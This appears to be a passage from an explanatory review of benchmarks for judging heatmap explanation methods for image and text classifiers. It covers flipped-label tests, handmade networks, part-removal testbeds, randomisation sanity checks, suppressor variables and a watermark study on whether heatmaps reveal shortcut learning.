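*p*\* = max(*r*, 1 − *r*).

With *r* = 0.8, a perfect expert on birds would score 80%. With *r* = 0.5, the new labels are random, so the expert would do no better than guessing.

The researchers then edit the photographs according to the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to all the positive ones. A network can now reach 100% accuracy, but only by using the watermark. If its true accuracy is above *p*\*, it must be using the watermark.

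A network could still beat *p*\* on a limited test set by luck. For *N* test pictures, the chance of scoring *p* or better without using the added cue is at most

Σ C(*N*, *n*)·(*p*\*)ⁿ·(1 − *p*\*)ᴺ⁻ⁿ, summed from *n* = *pN* (rounded down) to *N*,

where C(*N*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* pictures out of *N*. Zhou and colleagues had 200 test pictures for each pair of species, so 95% accuracy means 190 correct answers. If *p*\* is 0.5, the chance of this is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If *p*\* is 0.8, it is about one in a billion. With only 20 test pictures and *p*\* = 0.8, it would be about 7%, which is too high for a safe conclusion.

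The researchers also have to decide which pixels a correct heatmap may highlight. Suppose positive pictures have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. A network might predict "negative" because there is nothing at the top, and a faithful heatmap would highlight that empty strip. Zhou and colleagues therefore accept any pixel that at least one of the possible edits would change, an area they call the joint effective region. The two earlier benchmarks often accepted only the area that belonged to the class in question, so they could have rejected heatmaps that correctly highlighted where a feature was missing.

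For the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with *r* = 0.5. Each learned to separate two similar bird species, with one of five cues added to the images: blurring around the edges, a darker centre, a colour shift in a stripe, noise in a stripe, or a watermark. About 70 reached more than 95% accuracy, and the researchers tested five heatmap methods on those. They measured what percentage of each heatmap's total importance fell inside the joint effective region. This percentage should have been nearly 100%.

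None of the methods consistently came close. SHAP did best, averaging 69%. A heatmap of random noise would have scored about 40%, because the region covered 40% of the picture on average. The other methods were plain gradients, SmoothGrad, GradCAM and LIME. They often detected a watermark better when it was present than when its absence was the reason for the answer.

The researchers also followed the networks during training. A network whose accuracy is rising must be relying more on the added cue, so the heatmaps should have shifted towards it. Only SHAP's heatmaps clearly did, and only for watermarks.

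Expecting 100% may be a little too strict, because accuracy depends on the network's answers, whereas a heatmap explains its score. If nine tenths of a network's score came from the watermark and one tenth from feather colour, the network could still classify every picture correctly, but a faithful heatmap would place a tenth of the importance outside the region. This could well happen because a large network can memorise some of its randomly labelled training pictures by their feathers. But it would have to happen on a very large scale to account for the 31% that SHAP places outside the region.

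The guarantee weakens as the original labels become informative again. Zhou and colleagues calculated that, for a perfect classifier, the added cue should receive at least 1.5 − *r* of the total Shapley value. This minimum is 100% at *r* = 0.5, 70% at *r* = 0.8 and 50% at *r* = 1. They trained 120 more networks with different values of *r*, and most methods did not follow this pattern. Even SHAP, which is supposed to approximate Shapley values, followed it clearly only for watermarks.

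The same procedure works for text. Zhou and colleagues gave random labels to beer reviews, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A network learned to predict the labels with over 97% accuracy. Many people had treated attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to the network's summary of the sentence, as an explanation. Only the articles predicted the label, but they received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

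### Writing the weights by hand

Reassigning labels still leaves the network's internal calculation unknown. In AttributionLab, Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing every weight themselves instead of training the network.

Their main network looks at pictures with four coloured patches on a dark grey background and reports which colour covers the most pixels. It consists of the same parts as an ordinary image network, including the function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. Computers store a colour as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. The network first needs a way to test whether such a number *x* is larger than *i*:

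*I*₍>ᵢ₎(*x*) = ReLU(ReLU(*x* − *i*) − ReLU(*x* − *i* − 1)).

For whole numbers this is 1 if *x* is larger than *i* and 0 otherwise. If *i* is 5 and *x* is 8, for example, it gives 3 − 2 = 1. A number equals *N* if it is larger than *N* − 1 but not larger than *N*, so the network can recognise *N* with

*I*ₙ(*x*) = ReLU(*I*₍>ₙ₋₁₎(*x*) − *I*₍>ₙ₎(*x*)).

To detect a colour (*R*, *G*, *B*) in a pixel (*r*, *g*, *b*), it combines three of these:

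*C*(*r*, *g*, *b*) = ReLU(*I*_R(*r*) + *I*_G(*g*) + *I*_B(*b*) − 2).

For an orange with the values (255, 127, 0), a pixel of exactly that colour gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. A pixel with the values (255, 127, 5) gives 1 + 1 + 0 − 2 = 0. Later layers add up the pixels of each colour, and the colour with the largest total is the answer. So every pixel of that colour counts in favour of the answer, every pixel of another patch colour counts equally against it, and the background has no effect.

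Trained networks often behave unpredictably on inputs unlike their training data. To imitate this, Zhang and colleagues added channels that switch on for any unfamiliar colour and disturb the totals at random. They calculated each heatmap's F1 score against the correct answer and counted 0.5 or higher as a pass.

| Method | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | starts from a black picture | fail |
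| Integrated gradients | starts from the true background colour | pass |
| Occlusion | covers patches with black | fail |
| Occlusion | covers patches with the true background colour | pass |
| LIME | Felzenszwalb segmentation | fail |
| LIME | Quickshift or SAM segmentation | pass |
| DeepSHAP | ignoring whether importance is positive or negative | pass |
| DeepSHAP | positive or negative importance alone | fail |
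| GradCAM, IBA, extremal perturbation | positive importance only, blurred answer key | pass |

Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a gradual path from a baseline picture to the real one. Whether it passed depended on whether the baseline was black or the true background colour, (20, 20, 20), which a person can hardly distinguish from black. LIME first divides the picture into segments and gives each one a single score, so the segmentation limits how accurate it can be. DeepSHAP found the right pixels but often gave neighbouring pixels of the same colour opposite signs.

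When a method fails with a black baseline, it may be correctly measuring something the developers did not mean to measure. Black is an unfamiliar colour to this network and disturbs the totals, so painting the background black really does change the output. There is therefore some reason for a method that compares the picture with a black one to assign importance to the background. The result is still just as misleading for a user, and nobody knows the right baseline for a real network.

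Zhang and colleagues also built a network that counts white pixels and outputs the remainder after division by 30. It has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights. On this network, LRP, DeepSHAP and integrated gradients were nearly perfect. IBA, which limits the information that passes through a hidden layer, came second of eight methods on the colour task but here did worse than everything except artificial heatmaps of random or constant values. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the researchers graded only positive importance in the colour ranking and all importance here. Still, we evidently can't infer much about how methods will rank on one handmade network from how they rank on another.

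Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, cite the Rashomon effect as their reason for setting weights by hand, and build a separate small network for each behaviour they want to test. In one network, a feature cancels the effect of another, as a recent dose of fever medicine makes a normal temperature less reassuring. In another, a value of zero matters, as it does for a heart rate. The tests also exposed a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements one of the methods. For pictures, however, the package uses shapes and dinosaurs on textured backgrounds, and a good method is expected to favour the foreground if the network is well trained. This assumes that a well-trained network relies on the foreground, and handmade weights were supposed to remove the need for such an assumption.

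Zhang and colleagues did not cover transformers, the networks used in language models, though other researchers have written compilers that turn a program into transformer weights.

### Removing parts and measuring the change

Researchers can also leave training unchanged and test what the trained network depends on by removing something from the input. As with painting over the tag, the network may react to the edit itself.

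Many researchers score heatmaps with a test called insertion, in which they add pixels to a blank picture in order of importance and watch the output. In AttributionLab, Zhang and colleagues ranked eight methods this way and compared the result with the true ranking. The correlation was 0.02, practically none, when unfamiliar colours disturbed the network, and 0.42 when they did not.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, solve this problem by training on incomplete pictures. They use computer graphics to draw cartoon birds with a beak, eyes, feet, wings and a tail. The available designs allow 2,592 combinations, of which they chose 50 as species. In half of the 50,000 training pictures they removed between zero and five randomly chosen parts, and they accepted any species that fitted the parts that were left. A bird without a beak is therefore nothing unusual for the network,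 and the computer can draw the background that the beak was hiding. They define the importance of a part as

*g* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without the part),

where *f* is the network's score for the species. If the score is 10 for the whole bird, 4 without the tail and 9 without the feet, the tail has an importance of 6 and the feet 1.

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and methods. Most methods were fairly good at finding which parts mattered but much worse at ranking them. The ranking score is 1 for perfect agreement with the measured importance and 0.5 for no correlation. Scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.79, excluding LIME, which gives no ranking in their version. GradCAM scored 0.75 on one network and 0.55 on another.

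Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the measured importances depend on the assumption that the parts act separately. Suppose a network recognises a species if either the right beak or the right tail is present. Removing just one of them changes nothing, because the other is enough. Both therefore get an importance of 0, although the network would fail if both were removed. A heatmap that correctly highlighted both would score badly.

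FunnyBirds probably has this kind of redundancy, because its 50 species use so few of the possible combinations of parts. If the species are a random selection, the remaining four parts should still identify a bird about 86% of the time when its tail is missing, and more often when any other part is missing instead. The network's score for the right species may therefore fall only a little whichever part is missing. Such small changes are hard to rank, and it may not matter much if a heatmap ranks them wrongly.

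Miró-Nicolau and colleagues later extended the approach to other kinds of data. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, which left 47 distinguishable species. They then turned each silhouette into a time series by recording the distance from the centre at each point along the outline, so removing the wings from the drawing changes a stretch of the series. They also made a table with three numerical features, each ranging from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A number has no parts to remove, so they lowered it by one step instead.

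They tested nine methods, counting two versions of T-SHAP (a variant of SHAP for time series) separately. The table gives the average overlap between each method's importance scores and the measured ones, where 1 is a perfect match. A dash means they did not test the method on that kind of data.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | – |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
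| Gradient | 0.38 | – | 0.98 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | – | 0.39 | – |
| T-SHAP, sliding window | – | 0.42 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.78 |

The only excellent result is the gradient's 0.98 on tables, and it depends heavily on how the researchers measured importance. They lowered a feature by 0.01 and recorded the change, which is almost the same as calculating the gradient. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and KernelSHAP instead compare the feature's value with zero, and the two comparisons can give completely different results.

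The labels in the table come from a formula that contains 0.5·sin(π*x*₁/2) + 0.25·sin(π*x*₂/2). When *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0.2, lowering *x*₁ by 0.01 reduces the sum by about 0.00006, and lowering *x*₂ by the same amount reduces it by 0.0037, so *x*₂ looks 60 times as important. Setting *x*₁ to zero reduces the sum by 0.5, and setting *x*₂ to zero reduces it by 0.08, so *x*₁ looks six times as important. Both calculations are correct, but a doctor who asks which measurement led to a diagnosis is probably asking about the larger change to the inputs.

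On silhouettes, the ranking of the methods depends on the measure. LIME had the worst overlap but the best score, 0.93, on a measure of whether a method gives relevant pixels higher scores than random ones. The gradient scored 0.50, which is no better than chance. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that LIME's segmentation lets it separate the bird from the background well, but that it does not divide the importance correctly among the parts. On time series, they think KernelSHAP failed because it treats each point as independent of its neighbours, and perhaps because they gave it only a few reference examples to save computing time.

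### What each repair costs

The horse classifier is convenient for comparing the three approaches. The hooves and the tag both predicted the label, and a single number *w* described how much the network relied on the hooves.

With label reassignment, researchers would shuffle the labels of real photographs and add tags that match the new labels. The photographs and the training stay realistic, but the hooves no longer help predict the label, so *w* has to be close to 0. This tests the heatmap on a network with only one useful cue, while the real classifier had two competing cues. If the researchers made the hooves predictive again, they would no longer know how much the network relied on each cue.

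Anyone who writes a network's weights by hand can set *w* to 0.4 and so know its exact value. But the inner workings of this network may be unlike anything training would produce. Its colour detector responds to exactly one of 16.7 million colours, whereas a trained network would probably respond to similar shades as well. A method could fail on this detector and work on trained networks, or the reverse.

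If the researchers remove parts, they can work with whatever *w* the training produced. They need pictures, usually cartoons, from which they can cleanly remove the hooves or the tag, and a training set that includes horses without these parts. Adding incomplete horses to the training set also changes what the network learns, because some horses now have no tag and using the hooves helps to classify them.

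| | Flipping labels | Setting weights by hand | Removing parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | edited photographs or text | artificial | artificial |
| Network | trained | handmade | trained |
| What the researchers know | which region makes the high accuracy possible | every step of the calculation | how the output changes when one part is missing |
| What they don't know | how the network uses the region, and how much other pixels affect its score | whether a trained network would work this way | how the parts work together |

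The choice therefore depends on the kind of mistake one wants to find. Handmade networks are good for catching wrong signs and faulty software, because the right answer is certain. Removing parts is better for testing whether a method ranks features correctly on a trained network, as long as the removal matches the question. Flipped labels come closest to the task of finding shortcuts in a real collection of photographs. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers, before explaining their actual model, use flipped labels to train similar models that are certain to rely on a known cue, and check that their chosen method highlights it.

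## Do heatmaps show what the model learned?

If a heatmap shows what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses what it has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested heatmap methods this way. The tests can be run without knowing the correct heatmap, because they only compare heatmaps from the trained network with heatmaps made after its learning has been destroyed.

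### Heatmaps of ruined networks

Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input until no learned weights were left. The largest network was Inception v3, a standard ImageNet network, and the smaller ones classified handwritten digits or pictures of clothes. The researchers also shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. On new pictures, these networks did no better than guessing.

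Plain gradients and GradCAM, which marks broad regions using the last convolutional layer, gave clearly different heatmaps when the network's weights were random. Heatmaps from guided backpropagation, which calculates gradients but discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed. Neither did those from Guided GradCAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's output by GradCAM's. Both methods' heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. An edge detector outlines a bird well, and a person who expects the network to rely on the bird will probably accept the outline as an explanation.

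After the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, a person could still make out the bird in the integrated gradients heatmap, but many pixels had changed sign, switching between counting for and against the answer. The heatmap was still similar to the original if one ignored the signs, but unrelated to it if one included them.

In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) had already made this point about an earlier version of the work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. They had helped develop integrated gradients, and they objected to dropping the signs and counting the black pixels. Integrated gradients always gives zero to a pixel that equals the baseline, which was black here. Nearly 80% of a typical digit picture is black, so two heatmaps of the same digit agree on most pixels whatever the networks are like.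 Without those pixels, the rank correlation between the heatmaps of the trained and random networks fell from nearly 1 to about 0.4, which is about what you get by multiplying one picture by two unrelated sets of random numbers. With the signs restored, the correlation was zero.

Sundararajan and Taly cautioned that this did not prove the method trustworthy. It also doesn't help a user whose software draws heatmaps without showing which values are positive and which are negative, and both researchers agreed that such heatmaps can mislead.

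The choice of task matters too. If each picture contains one object on a plain background, a good heatmap would roughly outline the object, so a good method is hard to tell apart from an edge detector. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks. Its heatmaps for trained networks highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those for random networks. So the method depends on the weights to some extent, although the 2018 tests had not detected this.

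Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network*, object that the tests reward noise. Several of them had developed LRP. A common measure of how similar two heatmaps *A* and *B* are, SSIM, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + *C*) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + *C*),

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and *C* is a small constant. Two heatmaps of pure static have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero and they count as very different. A method that drew random dots would therefore pass with an excellent score. Plain gradients are noisy, which may be part of the reason they did well. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes a version of the test that uses sampling to reduce the effect of noise.

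Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same when a network's upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the lake affect the output, so it should stay dark in the heatmap. This is a good reason not to rank methods by how much their heatmaps change. But the argument applies only while the lower layers are intact, and the heatmaps of guided backpropagation still looked the same when every layer was random.

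Researchers still run the test on new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). It can rule out a method that ignores the network, but passing it is only weak evidence that a method's heatmaps are right.

### A feature that helps without predicting anything

Heatmaps can also mislead when they depend on the weights exactly as they should. Suppose a disease raises blood pressure. Blood pressure also rises with age, but the disease is equally common at every age. Let *z* be +1 for a sick patient and −1 for a healthy one, and let *s* be +1 for an old patient and −1 for a young one. A classifier receives two features, blood pressure and age, measured in convenient units:

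*x*₁ = *z* + *s* and *x*₂ = *s*.

The best linear model gives *x*₁ a weight of +1 and *x*₂ a weight of −1, because *x*₁ − *x*₂ = *z*. The table lists the four kinds of patient, which are equally common.

| Patient | Blood pressure, *x*₁ | Age, *x*₂ | Output, *x*₁ − *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, old | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sick, young | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Healthy, old | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Healthy, young | −2 | −1 | −1 |

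Age alone gives 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. Blood pressure alone gives 75%, because a reading of 0 could come from a sick young patient or a healthy old one. Both together give 100%. Age is a suppressor variable, a feature that does not predict the label by itself but helps the model cancel noise in another feature.

A gradient method returns the weights, so it gives age as much importance as blood pressure. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero multiplies each weight by the feature's value. For the sick young patient, it gives blood pressure an importance of 0 and age an importance of 1. A doctor who saw this would probably conclude that youth is a sign of the disease.

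Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what many methods do in a more general version of this problem. There the noise in the two features has standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation of *c*, and the best weights satisfy

*w*₂ / *w*₁ = −*c* · σ₁ / σ₂.

When *c* = 0.8 and the first feature has twice as much noise as the second, the uninformative feature gets 1.6 times the weight of the informative one. Most of the methods analysed gave the uninformative feature some importance.

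Common tests of faithfulness do the same. They remove a feature and record how much the model's performance drops. In the blood pressure example, setting the weight of age to zero raises the mean squared error from 0 to 1, and setting the weight of blood pressure to zero raises it to 2. A method that highlighted only blood pressure would therefore get a lower score for leaving out age.

The activation pattern is one method that leaves out the suppressor. For a linear model, it measures how each feature varies with the model's output. In the example, it gives 1 for blood pressure and 0 for age.

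Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, list the methods that mark suppressors as important, including LIME, SHAP, LRP, integrated gradients and plain gradients. They propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property, which says that any feature a method marks as important must be statistically associated with the label. They argue that people rely on this property whenever they use a heatmap to judge a model or look for the causes of a disease. If a method lacks it, an expert who sees age marked as important may reject a good model. A regulator may think that a model discriminates by sex when it only uses sex to correct a measurement whose normal level differs between men and women.

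### Tetrominoes on noise

The blood pressure example has only two features and a linear model. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built a testbed to see whether the problem also affects neural networks and images. Their pictures are 64 pixels wide and contain tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris. There are four tasks:

- a T at the top left or an L at the bottom right, added to the background
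- the same shapes, multiplied with the background
- a T or an L in any position and turned in any of four directions
- both shapes in every picture, each lighter or darker than the background, where the label depends on whether they match.

Each task comes with three backgrounds: independent random noise in every pixel, smoothed noise, and photographs from ImageNet. Smoothing creates suppressors because a pixel just outside the T then contains almost the same noise as a pixel just inside it, but without the shape, much as age contains the noise in blood pressure.

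Clark and colleagues applied sixteen explanation methods to three kinds of model and compared the heatmaps with four images that involve no model: the outputs of two edge detectors, random values, and the picture itself. Popular methods were often no better than the edge detectors or random values at assigning importance to the tetrominoes. The heatmaps also differed greatly between kinds of model that solved the same task.

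The answer key marks the shapes in the picture, so it is ground truth about the data. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that a network may use only part of a shape, so one of their measures doesn't penalise a heatmap for leaving part of it out. Any importance the heatmap assigns outside the shapes still counts as an error.

The accuracies suggest that some of this importance was faithful to the classifier. On the simplest task with independent noise, a linear classifier reached 89.7% accuracy when the shape made up 3% of the mixture. With smoothed noise it reached 100%, although the shape made up only 2%. It most likely used background pixels to estimate the noise and subtract it. A heatmap that highlighted those pixels would score badly even though it showed what the classifier did.

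### The watermark study

In February 2026 the same group published *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues), an experiment on photographs. They collected 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection. In the confounded version, a watermark (a pale, translucent logo with some text) appears near the top of 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the balanced version, it appears on half of the pictures of each animal. The third version has no watermarks.

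They trained small convolutional networks on each version, using five random divisions of the data and five random starting points. The table gives the networks' AUROC, the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen dog picture a higher score for "dog" than a randomly chosen cat picture. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Training pictures | Confounded test | Balanced test | No watermarks in test |
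|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained on confounded pictures had evidently learned the shortcut, because their score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the label. They had also learned something about the animals, since a classifier that used only the watermark would score 0.80 on the confounded test and 0.50 on the balanced one.

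The researchers then took every test picture with and without the watermark and drew heatmaps with five methods: Deconvolution (a relative of guided backpropagation), integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP, and two versions of LRP called LRP-ε and LRP-αβ. For comparison, they also used an edge detector and the brightness of the picture itself. They removed the signs from all the heatmaps and calculated the relative importance of the watermarked area:

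RIW = (average importance of a pixel in the watermark) / (average importance of a pixel in the whole picture).

The watermark covers about 12% of the picture, so an RIW of 1 means that the watermark gets 12% of the importance, and an RIW of 2 means that it gets 24%. RIW can also be computed for the same pixels in a picture without the watermark.

Clark and colleagues considered five hypotheses about what determines this number.

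| Hypothesis | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Informativeness | RIW is highest for networks trained on confounded pictures, whether or not the test picture has the watermark |
| Suppression | RIW is high for networks trained on balanced pictures too, because they learned to subtract the watermark |
| Outliers | RIW is high only for networks that never saw a watermark in training |
| Salience | RIW is high for every network when the watermark is visible, because it is bright and has sharp edges |
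| None of these, or a mixture | no single pattern |

Only the first two would mean that a heatmap reflects what the network learned, and only informativeness would make heatmaps a good way to find shortcuts.

The results fit salience best. Without the watermark, the average RIW was between 1.0 and 1.2 for every method and kind of training. With the watermark, the averages over cats and dogs were as follows:

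| Training pictures | Deconvolution | Integrated gradients | Gradient SHAP | LRP-ε | LRP-αβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Balanced | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| No watermarks | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

The edge detector, which does not use a network, also gave 1.7. The watermark stood out most in the heatmaps for networks that had not been trained on watermarked images. A developer could not have told from one of these heatmaps whether the network had learned the shortcut.

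The researchers calculated how much of the variation in RIW each factor accounted for (R²). Whether the test picture had a watermark accounted for 45% to 67%, depending on the method. Whether the network had trained on confounded or balanced pictures accounted for 2% or 3%. Results were similar when the watermark appeared in a random place in each picture.

The 3% slightly understates the effect of training. The calculation pools pictures with and without the watermark, so it counts the large effect of the watermark's presence as variation that training doesn't explain. With LRP-αβ, adding the watermark raised RIW by about 40% more in the confounded networks than in the balanced ones. With integrated gradients, the difference was about 14%. These differences are real, but a developer could see them only by comparing the network with a second one trained on balanced data, and a developer who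 can build that second network can find the shortcut from the accuracies.

Training accounts for more of the variation, 8% to 31%, when the analysis includes the networks that never saw a watermark. It accounts for up to 33% when these networks are compared only with the balanced ones. Clark and colleagues accept that novelty and informativeness both have some effect.

Another experiment changed the brightness of whole pictures of animals and vehicles. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brighter pictures and less in darker ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. The fifth, deconvolution, responded to the changes only in networks for which lightness predicted the label, which is what a developer would want.

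### Signs, baselines and averaging

Some of the points in the developers' replies to the randomisation tests also apply to the watermark study, which came years later. Clark and colleagues removed the signs from their heatmap values, as Adebayo and colleagues had in some of their comparisons. The watermark should count towards "dog" in a network that has learned the shortcut, but should not consistently count for or against it in a network trained on balanced pictures. Heatmaps with signs might therefore separate the two networks better than RIW does, though the study did not test this.

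The baseline probably explains a strange result in the study. Computers usually store black as 0 and white as 1. Clark and colleagues reversed this and trained new networks, which were just as accurate. Adding the watermark now lowered the area's importance under LRP-ε, Gradient SHAP and, in most cases, integrated gradients, but still raised it under Deconvolution and LRP-αβ.

Integrated gradients multiplies a pixel's distance from the baseline by the average sensitivity of the output to that pixel. The baseline was zero in both experiments, which means a black picture in the usual code and a white one in the reversed code. A watermark pixel with a brightness of 0.9 is therefore 0.9 away from the baseline in the usual code and 0.1 away in the reversed one. If the output is equally sensitive to the pixel in both cases, the pixel gets nine times as much importance in the usual code. Few users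 would expect a watermark's importance to depend on whether black or white is coded as zero.

Averaging heatmaps is less promising. SmoothGrad adds random noise to copies of a picture and averages their heatmaps, which removes much of the static. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses about 50 copies and notes that nobody knows whether the static comes from the method or reflects something in the network. In a linear model, every copy has the same gradient, so averaging doesn't change the importance given to a suppressor. A watermark is present in every copy, so averaging would probably make it clearer in the heatmap.

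The watermark study's most important gap is that it does not report how much each network's output changed when the researchers added the watermark to a picture. We therefore can't tell how much importance a faithful heatmap should have given the watermark. The networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean pictures but 0.87 or 0.85 on sets that included watermarked ones. The watermark lowered their scores, so a heatmap that highlights it may be right about those networks. The balanced networks may have used the watermarked pixels to infer what was underneath. The study therefore gives strong evidence that a bright watermark in a heatmap is not a sign of a learned shortcut, but weaker evidence for the researchers' broader claim that heatmaps are largely independent of the model.

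It also covers only one type of small network, with the explanation methods at their default settings. Clark and colleagues defend the defaults by arguing that tuning a method requires examples with known answers, which users rarely have.

### What remains of the horse and the tag

The study was partly a response to Lapuschkin and colleagues' horse classifier, whose heatmap was brightest at the copyright tag. Clark and colleagues used LRP with the same settings and found that it highlights a watermark even in networks whose training data did not link it to either class. They conclude that the horse heatmap may have been right by coincidence, since the tag was a shortcut but LRP may have highlighted it only because it was conspicuous.

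However, removing or adding the tag changed the horse classifier's answer, so the finding that it relied on the tag doesn't depend on the heatmap. Salience also can't fully explain why the heatmaps of Lapuschkin and colleagues' two models differed, since the neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider. That comparison is less controlled than the one in the watermark study, because the two models had very different designs.

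The 2026 results do undermine the inference from that one success to heatmaps in general. A method that highlights most conspicuous objects will highlight conspicuous shortcuts, but it will falsely flag just as many harmless objects. It may also miss a shortcut that is hard to see.

The same problem can arise in testbeds. Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, added artificial lesions to brain scans and trained networks to tell round lesions from irregular ones. Most heatmaps highlighted most of the lesions, although the methods varied widely in precision. But the lesions were pale spots on darker tissue. The 2026 study warns that structures like these can make a method look better than it is, and recommends hiding the informative features more subtly.

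### Must an important feature be informative?

Much of the disagreement is about what "important" should mean. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) distinguish features that influence a model's output from features associated with the label, and argue that a method should highlight only the latter. In the blood pressure example, both features influence the output, but only blood pressure is associated with the label.

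People who want heatmaps to be faithful reply that the model does use age. If someone enters the wrong age for a sick young patient, the diagnosis can change, and an explanation that left age out would hide this. Binder and colleagues likewise hold that an explanation should describe the function the model computes. Researchers don't divide neatly between the two positions, since Klaus-Robert Müller is an author of both papers.

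No method can satisfy both the statistical association property and sensitivity, a rule proposed in the paper that introduced integrated gradients. Under sensitivity, if an input differs from the baseline in one feature and the output is different, that feature must get some importance. The sick young patient has the values (0, −1) and the baseline is (0, 0). Only age differs, and the output changes from 0 to 1, so sensitivity requires that age get some importance, while the statistical association property requires that it get none.

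Haufe and colleagues question whether the model "uses" age at all, because its output always equals *z*, which is independent of age. This is true of changes in the patient. If a patient grows older, blood pressure and age rise together and the output stays the same. But if a clerk changes only the age in the record, the output changes. The two cases reflect different but reasonable meanings of "use", and a developer worried about typing errors needs a different one from a scientist looking for causes.

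Taken literally, requiring each feature to be informative by itself would also rule out features that determine the label only in combination. In the XAI-TRIS task where the label depends on whether the T and the L match, each shape is light as often in one class as in the other. Neither shape by itself helps predict the label, just as age by itself doesn't help predict the disease. A method would therefore not be allowed to highlight either shape, although together they determine the label completely. XAI-TRIS avoids this problem by also counting features as important if the task's design connects them to the label, but nobody has a list of such features for real data.

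Even if a feature's importance is defined as how much the model uses it, the amount depends on what the feature is compared with. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) studied a common faithfulness test that deletes the most important pixels and measures how far the output falls. It proved that, even for a linear model, which explanation method scores best depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. Integrated gradients is among the best possible methods when the pixels are set to zero, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad are among the best when random noise is added to the pixels instead. Changing the replacement also changed the ranking of methods on ResNet-50.

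To find shortcuts, a developer needs to know both whether a cue predicts the label and whether the model relies on it. A heatmap can at best suggest that the model relies on the cue. The developer can check whether the cue predicts the label by counting how often it appears in each class, and can test whether the model relies on it by editing the inputs.

This would separate the networks in the watermark study. In the confounded collection, the watermark is four times as common on dogs as on cats, and networks trained on that collection do badly when that changes. In the balanced collection, the watermark is equally common on both, and the networks score 0.89 with or without it. Their heatmaps highlight the watermark almost as strongly as those of the confounded networks, but there is no shortcut to remove, and Clark and colleagues warn that trying to "correct" such a network could make it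 less accurate.

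## Can explanations reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected?

Researchers can count a cue or edit it in and out of pictures only if they already suspect that the classifier relies on it, and for years nobody suspected the copyright tags in PASCAL VOC.

To confirm a suspected shortcut, a developer picks a picture that contains the cue, requests an explanation for the class the cue predicts, and checks whether the explanation highlights the cue. Without a suspicion, the developer doesn't know which picture or class to pick, or what to look for. If a cue appears in a share *p* of the pictures, the chance that *n* randomly chosen pictures all lack it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. About a fifth of the horse pictures had the copyright tag, so somebody who looked at ten random heatmaps would miss it about 11% of the time. If a cue appears in 1% of the pictures, the developer must look at about 300 heatmaps to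 have a 95% chance of seeing it. The developer must then recognise that the highlighted cue matters, although many harmless things are highlighted too.

Some shortcuts may not show up however many heatmaps the developer looks at. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) points out that heatmaps can miss a model's sensitivity to the scale or colour profile of a picture, and argues that they cannot show the absence of a feature. Even if a heatmap highlights an empty strip of background, the viewer can't tell what was missing from it.

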